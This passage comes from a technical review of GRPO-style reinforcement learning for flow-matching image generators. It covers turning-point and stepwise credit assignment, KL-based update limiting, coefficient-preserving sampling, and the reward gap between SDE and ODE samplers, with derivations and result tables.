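| Flow-GRPO | 0.967 (3.86) | 0.958 (3.46) | 24.02 (3.97) |
| TempFlow-GRPO, branching only | 0.970 (3.40) | 0.969 (2.76) | 24.45 (3.86) |
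| TP-GRPO | 0.971 (3.96) | 0.972 (3.25) | 24.73 (3.96) |
| TP-GRPO, stricter rule | 0.973 (3.98) | 0.965 (3.48) | 24.67 (3.99) |

TP-GRPO's clearest gain over Flow-GRPO is on PickScore, as GenEval leaves little room for improvement. Without the KL penalty, TP-GRPO took about 700 training steps to reach the PickScore that Flow-GRPO reached in 2,300. Each TP-GRPO step takes longer because of the additional images, but TP-GRPO was also ahead at equal training time.

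The Stepwise paper uses the same gains without turning points. It saves computation by finishing each latent with only five ODE steps, however far it is from the end. Fewer than four steps gave noisy rewards, and more than five made almost no difference. All the images in a group start from the same noise.

TP-GRPO normalises the gains separately at each step, which makes the advantages of late steps as large as those of early ones. The Stepwise method instead pools the gains from all steps and images in a group and uses a single mean and standard deviation, so early steps, which have larger gains, keep more influence. In the Stepwise paper's ablation, normalising each step separately slowed learning. This result agrees with TempFlow-GRPO's analysis, in which dividing by each step's standard deviation discards information about how much that step matters. It also suggests that TP-GRPO might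 improve with pooled normalisation or a noise-based weight.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the Stepwise method learned faster than Flow-GRPO in all four combinations of prompts and reward model, and reached a better final reward in three. In three of the four, its advantage also held at equal training time. When trained on PickScore and tested on GenEval, both methods scored 0.60 without classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the Stepwise method scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO 0.68, so better credit assignment improved the final model only modestly. Giving each step partial credit for later gains worked less well than crediting it only with its own gain, which is some evidence against the reasoning behind turning points.

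### Limiting the divergence instead of the ratio

The methods above all keep PPO's clipping, which stops an update from a sample once its importance ratio has moved too far from 1. *Flow-DPPO* (June 2026) argues that this ratio is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. Let $d=\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{old}}$ be the change in a step's mean and $\sigma$ the step's standard deviation. The recorded latent is $\mu_{\text{old}}+\sigma\epsilon$, and the formula for two Gaussians gives

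$$\log r=\frac{\epsilon^\top d}{\sigma}-\frac{\|d\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The second term is minus the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the old and new policies. The first is random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\|d\|/\sigma=\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For small updates, the random term is much larger. If the KL is 0.005, the random term's standard deviation is 0.1, twenty times the KL.

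With a clipping interval from 0.9 to 1.1, about 32% of samples at this KL would have ratios outside the interval. At a step with four times the KL, about 38% would still have ratios inside it. Whether clipping stops an update therefore depends heavily on the noise the sampler drew. The ratio's average is exactly 1, but its typical value is below 1, so an interval centred on 1 also treats increases and decreases in probability differently.

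Flow-DPPO instead uses the exact KL, $\|d\|^2/2\sigma^2$, to measure how far the policy has moved. Training already computes both means. The method blocks a sample's update at a given step if the KL there exceeds a threshold $\delta$ and the update would move the policy further away. It still uses the random ratio to determine the direction. An update moves the policy further away when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1. Updates that move the policy back are always allowed, as in PPO.

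A single threshold does not make the steps equal in velocity. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, the same KL allows a velocity change nine times as large at $t=0.9$ as at $t=0.1$. What it does equalise is the change in each step's distribution, and this is the quantity that appears in the theory. For $K-1$ steps and rewards no larger than $\xi$ in absolute value, the paper proves that

$$J(\theta)-J(\theta_{\text{old}})\;\ge\;L-2\xi(K-1)(K-2)\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2.$$

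Here $L$ is the improvement predicted from the old samples with per-step ratios, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any step. For two Gaussians with equal variance, this distance depends only on the KL. With ten steps, $\xi=1$ and a largest KL of 0.005, the subtracted term is about 0.29. The bound is too pessimistic for choosing $\delta$ in practice, but it justifies limiting the divergence.

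The main experiments trained on several rewards at once, including GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a nine-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2. The comparison included GRPO-Guard, an earlier method that corrects the distribution of the ratios but still clips them. The columns for KL give the distance from the original model, in thousandths:

| Method | GenEval2, SD 3.5 | KL, SD 3.5 | GenEval2, FLUX.2 | KL, FLUX.2 |
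|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.4 | – | 25.4 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 39.9 | 3.81 | 46.8 | 0.79 |
| GRPO-Guard | 47.8 | 3.33 | 49.0 | 1.01 |
| Flow-DPPO | 48.1 | 2.49 | 57.7 | 0.49 |

On Stable Diffusion, Flow-DPPO scored almost the same as GRPO-Guard, so correcting the ratio seems enough to get most of its gain over Flow-GRPO. On FLUX.2, Flow-DPPO was clearly better than GRPO-Guard. It also stayed closer to the original model in both cases. However, with coefficients-preserving sampling and GenEval2 as the only reward, the FLUX.2 model moved further from the original under the new rule (0.68) than under clipping (0.24).

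Training collapsed without the directional condition, when the method blocked every update above the threshold, including those that would have moved the policy back. A loose threshold of $10^{-5}$ made training less stable, while a tight one of $10^{-7}$ slowed it at first but gave a slightly better final result. Flow-DPPO also kept improving when training used each batch of images twice, whereas Flow-GRPO levelled off or got worse. Reusing samples could save the most computation where generating them takes a lot of it, as with long videos.

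## September 2025: the excess noise in few-step SDE samples

Most of the methods above train on images from an SDE sampler that takes only a few steps. Liu and colleagues had seen colour drift and blur in such images but did not consider this a problem, since GRPO only compares rewards within a group.

Feng Wang and Zihao Yu disagreed in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, published in September 2025. They traced the defects to an error in the SDE sampler at every finite step, built a sampler without that error, and compared the two samplers in training.

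### Where the extra noise comes from

Every latent is a mixture of the estimated clean image and the estimated noise, $x_t=(1-t)\,\hat x_0+t\,\hat x_1$. An ODE step keeps both estimates and changes only their coefficients, to $1-t+h$ and $t-h$. These are the values that the straight path prescribes for time $t-h$. The SDE step also removes some of the estimated noise and adds fresh noise:

$$x_{t-h}=(1-t+h)\,\hat x_0+\Big(t-h-\frac{\sigma_t^2h}{2t}\Big)\hat x_1+\sigma_t\sqrt h\;\epsilon.$$

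The coefficient of the clean image is still correct. For the noise, suppose that $\hat x_1$ has unit variance, as real noise does, and is independent of $\epsilon$. The total noise variance is then

$$\Big(t-h-\frac{\sigma_t^2h}{2t}\Big)^2+\sigma_t^2h=(t-h)^2+\frac{\sigma_t^2h^2}{t}+\frac{\sigma_t^4h^2}{4t^2}.$$

The target is $(t-h)^2$, so the last two terms are excess. The final term is the surplus found earlier without the ODE step. The other term appears because the ODE step lowers the noise coefficient from $t$ to $t-h$ at the same time. Subtracting a fixed amount from a smaller coefficient reduces its square by less, so the correction removes less variance than the fresh noise adds.

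At $t=0.2$, Flow-GRPO's noise level $a=0.7$ gives $\sigma_t^2=0.1225$. After a step of $h=0.1$, the target noise standard deviation is 0.100. The actual variance is $0.0100+0.0061+0.0009=0.0171$, so the standard deviation is 0.131, or 31% too high. The fresh noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.111, which is already above the target. With $h=0.025$, the target is 0.175 and the actual standard deviation is 0.176, or 0.7% too high.

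Wang and Yu derive the same formula. Their theorem states the "noise level error" as the square root of the excess variance, which is 0.084 in the example. This is the standard deviation of the excess noise alone, and the total standard deviation rises by only 0.031. The variances removed and added at each step agree to first order in $h$, and the error is the second-order remainder. Wang and Yu instead attribute it to a mismatch between the amount removed, $\sigma_t^2h/2t$, and the amount added, $\sigma_t\sqrt h$, and *LaDi-RL* (2026) repeats this explanation. But those two quantities are coefficients, and there is no reason for them to be equal.

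An error of order $h^2$ per step adds up to one of order $h$ over a whole run. This agrees with the first-order error that *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* gives for Euler–Maruyama sampling in general. The accumulation is easy to follow when the data consist of a single image, because $\hat x_0$ is then always exact. Four steps of 0.025 from $t=0.2$ to 0.1 leave the latent with 4% too much noise, compared with 31% for one step of 0.1. In a ten-step run that has the correct amount of noise at $t=0.9$, the excess builds up to 38% by $t=0.1$.

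Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRECISE* that the excess-noise formula is exact in this single-image case. With real data, $\hat x_1$ is an average over the noise vectors that could have produced the latent, so its variance is below 1. In the earlier example with standard normal data, an SDE step from $t=0.5$ even left the total variance slightly too low, at 0.5012 instead of 0.52. The formula is therefore most accurate late in sampling, when the latent nearly determines the image.

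Zou and colleagues also measured the discretization error on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They compared single steps of a ten-step sampler with a reference that divides each step into 400 smaller ones and uses the same random noise. The root-mean-square error was 0.485 for the Euler–Maruyama step and 0.048 for a step that solves the same SDE while holding only $\hat x_0$ constant. The measurement used a noise level of 1.5, about twice Flow-GRPO's, so the error in Flow-GRPO's own training runs is probably smaller. Still, the comparison shows that the stepping method can cause most of the error, even with the same network and SDE.

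### The two ends of the schedule

Wang and Yu plotted the noise level of both samplers against the ideal for 1,000, 16 and 4 steps. Away from the ends of the schedule, the error grew as the number of steps fell. For DanceGRPO it was large near $t=0$, and for Flow-GRPO near $t=1$. The formula gives the same pattern. The table shows the noise standard deviation after a single step, divided by its target, for equal steps with $a=0.7$ (Flow-GRPO) and a constant 0.3 (DanceGRPO):

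| Step starts at | Sampler | 1,000 steps | 16 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t=1-h$ (second step) | Flow-GRPO | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| | DanceGRPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| $t=0.5$ | Flow-GRPO | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| | DanceGRPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| $t=2h$ (second-to-last step) | Flow-GRPO | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.49 |
| | DanceGRPO | 23.5 | 1.36 | 1.09 |

Flow-GRPO's excess noise near $t=1$ comes from its schedule, which has $1-t$ in the denominator. At $t=1-h$, $\sigma_t^2$ is about $a^2/h$, so the excess variance $\sigma_t^4h^2/4t^2$ is about $a^4/4=0.06$ however small the steps are. Near $t=0$, the relative error in the noise level also doesn't vanish as the steps shrink, but the noise level there is tiny. With 1,000 steps, the sampler reaches a noise level of 0.00125 instead of 0.001, a difference too small to see.

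DanceGRPO has the opposite problem. Its constant noise level is harmless early on, but near $t=0$ it adds far more noise than the latent should contain. Using more steps does not eliminate this error. Even with 1,000 steps, the noise in the latent has a standard deviation of 0.0235 after the second-to-last step, instead of 0.001. With DanceGRPO's usual 25 steps, if the last step also added noise, the finished latent would have a noise standard deviation of 0.075 instead of zero.

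The simplest remedy is to leave the noise out of the last step. According to Tong and colleagues, Flow-GRPO does this by default. The sampler then ends on $\hat x_0$, with no fresh noise added. That step has no probability density, so the policy gradient cannot train it, but this matters little because late steps barely affect the reward. However, the last estimate still starts from a latent that is too noisy. This makes no difference in the single-image example, because the estimate there is perfect. A real network removes about as much noise as its time input implies, so some of the excess can end up in the image.

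### Why noisy samples affect training

The excess noise can harm training in two ways, the first of which is by distorting the reward. Reward models such as PickScore were trained on clean images, and Wang and Yu argue that they score and rank noisy ones inaccurately. The group-relative advantage would cancel a drop in reward that was the same for every image in the group, as Liu and colleagues' defence of poor samples requires. But noise that ruins a smooth sky may be hardly visible in dense foliage, so it can change which image in the group gets the highest reward.

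The second is through the network's input. In its original training, the network's input had noise of standard deviation 0.1 whenever the time input was 0.1. In a ten-step SDE run, the standard deviation may be 0.138 at the same time input, so the network has to predict a velocity for a latent unlike any in its training data. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also notes that the discrepancy compounds with each step, and uses a different kind of stochastic sampler for this reason.

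Fine-tuning may partly adapt the network to latents with excess noise. That would help little afterwards, because people generate images with an ODE sampler, whose latents don't contain the excess. Wang and Yu list this larger gap between training and use as another drawback of the SDE sampler.

### The coefficient-preserving sampler

Wang and Yu require every step to satisfy two conditions. The coefficient of the clean image must be the one the schedule prescribes, and so must the total standard deviation of the noise. DDIM already satisfies both on the diffusion path, since its coefficients for estimated and fresh noise are chosen so that their squares add up to the right total. The same construction on the straight path, with $s$ for the standard deviation of the fresh noise, is

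$$x_{t-h}=(1-t+h)\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{(t-h)^2-s^2}\;\hat x_1+s\,\epsilon.$$

If $\hat x_1$ has unit variance, the noise variance is $(t-h)^2-s^2+s^2=(t-h)^2$, with no approximation. The square root requires $s\le t-h$, so Wang and Yu set $s=(t-h)\sin(\eta\pi/2)$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_{t-h}=(1-t+h)\,\hat x_0+(t-h)\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}2\Big)\hat x_1+\sin\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}2\Big)\epsilon\Big].$$

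They call this sampler Flow-CPS. Two independent noise vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the bracket amounts to turning the noise vector by an angle of $\eta\pi/2$ without changing its length. The sampler takes the ODE step at $\eta=0$. At $\eta=1$ it replaces all the estimated noise with new noise, which is how people usually sample from consistency models. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026) uses Flow-CPS to train few-step generators because it covers both cases.

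In the running example with $t=0.2$, $h=0.1$ and $\eta=0.7$, the angle is 63°. The coefficients are 0.045 for the estimated noise and 0.089 for the fresh noise, which combine in quadrature to exactly 0.100. At the last step $t-h$ is zero, so the fresh noise disappears for every $\eta$ without a separate rule to turn it off.

### A log-probability without the variance

For a given $x_t$, the next latent is again a Gaussian, with the mean

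$$\mu_\theta=(1-t+h)\,\hat x_0+(t-h)\cos\Big(\frac{\eta\pi}2\Big)\hat x_1$$

and standard deviation $s$. Its log-density is $-\|x_{t-h}-\mu_\theta\|^2/2s^2$ plus a constant, which is all that the importance ratio needs. But $s$ is zero at the last step and small just before it. Wang and Yu therefore drop the denominator and use

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-h}\mid x_t)=-\|x_{t-h}-\mu_\theta\|^2.$$

This multiplies the step's true log-density by $2s^2$, so it is no longer the log-probability of the step the sampler took, and it changes how much each step counts. The gradient of the true log-density with respect to the mean is $\epsilon/s$, and the simplified one's is $2s\,\epsilon$. With ten equal steps and $\eta=0.7$, $s$ is 0.713 for the step from $t=0.9$ and 0.089 for the step from $t=0.2$. The late step's gradient is therefore eight times as large as the early step's under the true density, but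 one-eighth as large under the simplified one. The mean is equally sensitive to the velocity at these two times, so the same ratios hold for gradients with respect to the velocity. At the last step, the recorded latent equals the mean, so that step contributes no policy gradient to the first update.

The simplified formula thus gives more weight to steps that add more noise. TempFlow-GRPO does this by design, though it multiplies each step's loss by the standard deviation rather than the variance. Wang and Yu present removing the denominator only as protection against division by small numbers, but they report that their algorithm failed to converge with it in place. When they also removed it from Flow-GRPO, training was faster at first but reached about the same final reward. Some of the faster learning reported for Flow-CPS could therefore come from the new weighting, but the higher final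 rewards probably do not.

### Results against Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

Wang and Yu kept the settings of the two original codebases and changed the sampler and the log-probability. Their final scores were:

| Reward | Model | Before training | Flow-GRPO or DanceGRPO | Flow-CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | FLUX.1-schnell | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| PickScore | FLUX.1-dev | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
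| HPSv2 (against DanceGRPO) | FLUX.1 | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.377 |
| Text rendering | SD 3.5 Medium | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
| GenEval, with KL penalty | SD 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| GenEval, without KL penalty | SD 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Flow-CPS gained most on the two rewards that measure how an image looks, which fits the diagnosis because noise should do the most damage there. On GenEval, Flow-CPS learned faster but ended at the same score. GenEval uses an object detector, which can count dogs in a grainy picture, and it also leaves little room for improvement at this level. In the PickScore runs, Flow-CPS was already ahead early in training, although both samplers started from the same score because the evaluation used no noise.

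The settings for PickScore were unfavourable to Flow-GRPO. FLUX.1-schnell trained with four steps and FLUX.1-dev with six, instead of Flow-GRPO's usual ten, and both samplers used a noise parameter of 0.9 instead of 0.7. With four equal steps and $a=0.9$, an SDE step from $t=0.5$ to 0.25 ends with 81% too much noise. In the HPSv2 comparison, the parameter was 0.7 for Flow-CPS and 0.3 for DanceGRPO. The two parameters mean different things, so equal values would not have made the test fairer. It is also unclear which model this comparison used, because the paper gives FLUX.1-schnell in one place and FLUX.1-dev in another.

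Both samplers worked best on text rendering at a noise level of 0.7, and neither converged properly at 0.1, so training still needs exploration after the excess noise is removed. Removing the excess noise also does not prevent reward hacking. Wang and Yu left out the KL penalty in most runs to save time, and they report that a higher reward often came with excessive detail.

Tests by another group mostly support the result. Zou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, the CLIP score and HPS together, keeping the Flow-GRPO code and changing only the sampler and its noise setting:

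| Training | Sampler | PickScore | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward (not trained on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 3,000 iterations | DanceGRPO | 22.43 | 0.340 | 1.350 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 23.24 | 0.377 | 1.627 |
| | Flow-CPS | 23.67 | 0.389 | 1.607 |
| 30 steps, 1,000 iterations | DanceGRPO | 22.24 | 0.330 | 1.082 |
| | Flow-GRPO | 23.23 | 0.374 | 1.528 |
| | Flow-CPS | 23.29 | 0.379 | 1.542 |

Flow-CPS leads Flow-GRPO by 0.43 on PickScore with 10 steps and by only 0.06 with 30. A discretization error would explain this pattern, but the two settings also differ in the number of iterations. In a separate test on PickScore alone, with 3,000 iterations at every setting, Flow-GRPO performed much worse with few steps.

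Flow-CPS did not keep its advantage on FLUX.2 Klein, a newer model with four billion parameters, which Zou and colleagues trained with 20 steps. Flow-CPS reached a PickScore of 22.49 and an aesthetic rating of 6.51, compared with 22.59 and 6.68 for Flow-GRPO. Zou and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so differences this small may be due to chance. Flow-CPS also led on only some measures in the ten-step runs, where Flow-GRPO had the higher ImageReward, a measure neither model was trained on.

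They also tested the step formula more directly by giving DanceGRPO a more accurate one while keeping its constant noise schedule. PickScore rose by 0.83 and HPS by 0.037. However, they also raised the noise level from 0.3 to 0.7, which the more accurate formula tolerated, so the gains reflect both less error and more exploration.

### The Stepwise paper's version

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* arrives at the same sampler from DDIM, and describes Wang and Yu's work as concurrent. The only difference is the amount of fresh noise:

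$$s=\eta\,(t-h)\sqrt{1-t},\qquad\eta=0.9.$$

Without the square root, every step would replace a fraction $\eta^2$ of the noise variance. The appendix of the Stepwise paper justifies the extra factor by a rough estimate of how strongly a disturbance at time $t$ affects the finished image. Early disturbances have more effect, so the sampler adds less noise there to even out the steps' contributions. (The main text describes the noise as greatest at $t=1$, but the formula makes it zero there.) With ten equal steps, the standard deviation of the fresh noise in the four samplers is:

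| | $t=0.9$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.2$ | $t=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for all noise after the step | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Flow-GRPO, $a=0.7$ | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| DanceGRPO, 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Flow-CPS, $\eta=0.7$ | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Stepwise paper, $\eta=0.9$ | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |

The two coefficient-preserving samplers differ greatly in when they explore. Flow-CPS adds most of its noise before the image's layout is settled, while the Stepwise version spreads it over the first half of sampling. As written, the Stepwise formula also makes the first step deterministic. All the images in a Stepwise group start from the same noise vector, so they would still be identical after that step.

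The paper reports that the new sampler substantially improved both Flow-GRPO and the Stepwise method, and that the Stepwise method still learned faster when both used it. Fixing the samples and the credit assignment therefore seem to help independently. The paper did not compare the new noise schedule with Wang and Yu's.

However, its algebra exaggerates the problem with Flow-GRPO. The correction for the estimated noise has the wrong sign, so the sampler appears to add estimated noise as well as fresh noise. In the running example, this would give a noise level of 0.171 instead of 0.131, or 71% too high instead of 31%. The conclusion that Flow-GRPO inflates the variance is still right.

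### What the new sampler gives up

Flow-CPS with $\eta=0.7$ replaces 79% of the noise variance at every step, regardless of the number of steps. It is therefore not a discretized SDE, because an SDE sampler adds noise in proportion to $\sqrt h$, which vanishes as the step size $h$ shrinks. Wang and Yu chose this design because they wanted diverse samples.

The policy gradient remains valid for Flow-CPS because it requires a Gaussian density for each step, and the steps don't have to come from an SDE. DPOK's bound on the KL between finished images also still applies, since it holds for any two Markov chains with the same starting noise. However, Flow-CPS no longer guarantees that the stochastic and ODE samplers have equal marginals, which was the reason to expect that training the stochastic sampler would also improve the ODE sampler.

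Zou and colleagues show what happens to the marginals. A latent on the true path contains an actual image $x_0$, but the sampler substitutes the average $\hat x_0$ of all the images that remain possible. If the sampler also replaces all the noise, the next latent is $(1-t+h)\,\hat x_0+(t-h)\,\epsilon$, and its covariance is too small by

$$(1-t+h)^2\;\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)\big].$$

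The missing part is the variation among the possible images. An ODE step also uses $\hat x_0$, but it keeps the matching noise estimate $\hat x_1$, and the errors in the two nearly cancel when the step is small. Replacing much of $\hat x_1$ prevents the cancellation.

The example with standard normal data shows how large the effect can be. At $t=0.5$ the variance is 0.5, and both estimates equal $x_t$. For a very short step of $h=0.01$, Flow-CPS with $\eta=0.7$ gives

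$$x_{t-h}=(0.51+0.49\times0.454)\,x_t+0.49\times0.891\,\epsilon,$$

with a variance of 0.459, although the true variance is still 0.500. More steps make this worse, because each one contracts the distribution again. Flow-CPS therefore has the right amount of noise for a known image but too little variety among images. In a test with data on two rings, Zou and colleagues found a bias in the marginals that persisted.

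The title of Wang and Yu's method and their claim that the SDE is "a first-order Taylor approximation of CPS" can obscure this. The theorem concerns a different sampler, Flow-CPWS, which replaces $s$ with $\sigma_t\sqrt h$. For small $h$ its noise coefficient is

$$\sqrt{(t-h)^2-\sigma_t^2h}\;\approx\;t-h-\frac{\sigma_t^2h}{2(t-h)}\;\approx\;t-h-\frac{\sigma_t^2h}{2t},$$

which is the coefficient in Flow-GRPO's step. The paper gives $\sigma_t^2h\ll t-h$ as a condition, but the expansion needs the stricter $\sigma_t^2h\ll(t-h)^2$. In the running example, $\sigma_t^2h=0.012$ is well below $t-h=0.1$, yet it exceeds $(t-h)^2=0.01$, and the formula asks for the square root of a negative number.

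A sampler can have the right coefficients and still follow an SDE if the share of noise it replaces shrinks as the step gets shorter. One example in Wang and Yu's appendices is SDE-DPM-Solver++1, an existing solver that satisfies both of their conditions exactly. For the step from $t=0.2$ to 0.1, it uses 0.044 of estimated noise and 0.090 of fresh noise. This is almost the same split as Flow-CPS with $\eta=0.7$, but SDE-DPM-Solver++1 replaces a smaller share when the step is shorter. The older SDE-DPM-Solver-1 ends the same step from 0.2 to 0.1 with about twice the intended noise.

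The other example keeps the Euler–Maruyama form but uses $\sigma_t=\eta\,(t-h)$ and divides by $t-h$ instead of $t$ in the correction. The resulting noise level is

$$(t-h)\sqrt{1+\Big(\frac{\eta^2h}2\Big)^2},$$

which is only 0.8% too high for $\eta=1$ and four steps. Wang and Yu show clean images from this sampler and recommend it where the properties of an SDE are needed, but their training experiments all use Flow-CPS. PRECISE, whose noise schedule belongs to the later work on exploration, also combines an SDE limit with exact coefficients.

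## October 2025 to October 2026: how much noise to train with

Flow-GRPO and many of its successors train on images from an SDE sampler, but people usually generate images with an ODE sampler. The two samplers have the same marginals only if the score computed from the model's velocity is still the true score of the latents. Policy-gradient updates do not enforce this, so a fine-tuned model may get high rewards in training but lower rewards when people sample from it with the ODE.

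Let $v_\theta$ be the fine-tuned velocity, $s_\theta=-(x+(1-t)v_\theta)/t$ the score that the SDE sampler derives from it, and $q_t$ the density of latents that follow the fine-tuned ODE. If one puts $q_t$ into the Fokker–Planck equation of the SDE sampler, everything cancels except

$$\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\;\nabla\cdot\big[q_t\,(s_\theta-\nabla\log q_t)\big].$$

The SDE sampler has the marginals $q_t$ only if this term is zero at every $t$. It is zero when $s_\theta=\nabla\log q_t$, that is, when the velocity matches its own score. Otherwise the two samplers' marginals can differ, probably by more when the training noise is stronger, because the term has a factor of $\sigma_t^2$.

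### Bounds on the reward gap

*Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference in expected reward between the two samplers the reward gap. It measures noise by a factor $\eta$, where $\eta=1$ is the full reverse SDE of ordinary diffusion sampling and $\eta=0$ is the ODE. Flow-GRPO's $a=0.7$ is about 0.5 on this scale.

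They first solve a one-dimensional example exactly. The data are standard normal, the noising process gives latents a variance of $1+t^2$ up to a final time $T$, and the reward is $-(x-1)^2$. Fine-tuning can change only one number, a shift $\theta$ in the score:

$$s_\theta(x,t)=-\frac{x+\theta}{1+t^2}.$$

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best shift moves the mean of the SDE samples to $1/(1+\beta/2)$. The ODE sampler uses the same shift but falls slightly short:

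$$\mu_{\text{ODE}}=\mu_{\text{SDE}}\;\frac{1-(1+T^2)^{-1/2}}{1-(1+T^2)^{-(1+\eta^2)/2}}.$$

For $T=10$, $\eta=1$ and $\beta=2$, the means are 0.50 and 0.455, and the expected rewards are −1.25 and −1.29. The reward gap of 0.037 is within the bound that Sheng and colleagues prove, which is $1/(2T)=0.05$ to leading order. For a noising process that keeps the variance constant, they state a bound of $e^{-T^2}/2$, but their proof gives $e^{-T^2/2}/2$. Only the bound from the proof fits the exact gap, which is 0.0055 at $T=3$ with the same $\eta$ and $\beta$.

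These examples offer limited reassurance because neither contains the mismatch that fine-tuning can create between a network's velocity and its score. The shifted score above is exactly the score of a normal distribution with mean $-\theta$ and variance $1+t^2$. The fine-tuned network is therefore a perfect model of shifted data, and its velocity still matches its own score. The samplers disagree only because both start from slightly the wrong noise, and the effect of that error fades over a long run. The same is true of the constant-variance example.

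For general networks, Sheng and colleagues make two assumptions. The score changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two latents, and its mean square is at most $A$. They start both samplers from the same noise and use Gronwall's inequality to limit how fast the expected squared distance between them can grow. With sampling time scaled to 1, this gives

$$W_2\le C\,\max(\eta,\eta^2)\,\sqrt{1+A},$$

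where the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ is the smallest root-mean-square distance over all ways of pairing the samples of one sampler with those of the other. If the reward changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of distance, the reward gap is at most $L_r$ times this bound.

The bound guarantees that the gap is finite, but it is too loose to predict how large the gap is, because the constant $C$ grows exponentially with $L$. The bound also applies unchanged to a pretrained model with exact scores, for which the true distance is zero, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. An object counter has no finite $L_r$, because its output jumps.

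### Does high-noise training help the ODE sampler?

The experiments are more useful. Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO for 200 training steps at three noise levels. DDIM's formula can fail above $\eta=1$, where it may call for more fresh noise than the latent should contain in total. They therefore used gDDIM, a generalisation in which the share of replaced noise approaches 100% as $\eta$ grows but never exceeds it. Each column below comes from models trained on the reward it shows:

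| Noise $\eta$ in training | ImageReward, ODE | ImageReward, SDE | PickScore, ODE | PickScore, SDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.32 | – | 20.69 | – |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 21.11 | 21.28 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 21.17 | 21.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 21.10 | 21.36 |

The ODE images score a little below the SDE images but far above the original model. Training at a noise level of 1.2 gave the highest-scoring ODE images for both rewards, and the benefit disappeared at 1.5. The differences are small for PickScore, and the table has no error ranges. All three noise levels are at least twice Flow-GRPO's, so the comparison doesn't show whether Flow-GRPO uses too little noise.

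Sheng and colleagues also tracked the gap during a longer PickScore run at $\eta=1.2$. Measured by ImageReward, it was 0.160 before training, 0.119 after 200 steps and 0.006 after 1,200. Measured by PickScore itself, it stayed between 0.09 and 0.18 with no clear trend. Exact samplers would have no gap before training, so finite steps, errors in the network or classifier-free guidance must have caused the initial one. Fine-tuning did not widen it for most of the run, but at step 1,476 the reward collapsed and the ImageReward gap jumped to 0.564 in favour of the SDE sampler. A good training score from SDE images is therefore weak evidence about the ODE images once a run becomes unstable.

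They repeated the comparison on FLUX.1 with MixGRPO, which adds noise only in a window of steps. The gap again shrank towards zero, this time with the ODE images slightly ahead on ImageReward. On the training prompts, $\eta=1.2$ did better than $\eta=1.0$.

### DenseGRPO: less noise where it always hurts

A single noise level for the whole trajectory may be too high for some steps and too low for others. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such steps by measuring how each step changes the reward. It uses the same stepwise gains as TP-GRPO, finishing the image with the ODE from the states before and after a step and subtracting the first image's score from the second's.

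With Flow-GRPO's $a=0.7$, ten steps and PickScore as the reward, every plotted trajectory had a negative gain at the second-to-last step, meaning that the noise added there led to a lower-scoring image than following the ODE would have. Lowering $a$ to 0.5 brought the positive and negative gains closer to balance. Raising it to 0.8 made rewards more varied at the first step but worsened the imbalance near the end.

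Deng and colleagues conclude that the noise at late steps is excessive and leaves training without positive examples. However, GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so even if every gain is negative, the least harmful draws get positive advantages and the update reinforces them.

The negative gains also point to an error in the sampler. An exact SDE step preserves the marginals, so completing the sampling with the ODE produces the same distribution of images whether it starts from the latents before the step or after it. The average gain of an exact step is therefore zero for any amount of noise. If all gains are negative, the sampler has left the correct marginals, and the most likely cause is the excess noise of few-step Euler–Maruyama sampling. Lowering $\sigma_t$ reduces that excess, but so would a more accurate step.

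DenseGRPO adjusts the noise by trial and error. It starts with a noise level $\psi(t)$ for each step and repeats four operations:

1. Sample many trajectories with the current levels.
2. Compute the gain of every step in every trajectory.
3. For each step, count the positive and the negative gains.
4. If the two counts differ by less than a threshold, raise $\psi(t)$ slightly; otherwise lower it slightly.

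For example, with 100 trajectories and a threshold of 10, a step with 52 positive and 48 negative gains would get more noise, while one with 20 positive and 80 negative would get less. Each step's noise level rises until the gains become unbalanced, then fluctuates around that point. The final $\psi(t)$ replaces all of $\sigma_t$, including the factor $\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$.

The main results use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flow-GRPO's three tasks. DeQA again measures image quality on DrawBench prompts:

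| Task | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO | DeQA, Flow-GRPO | DeQA, DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
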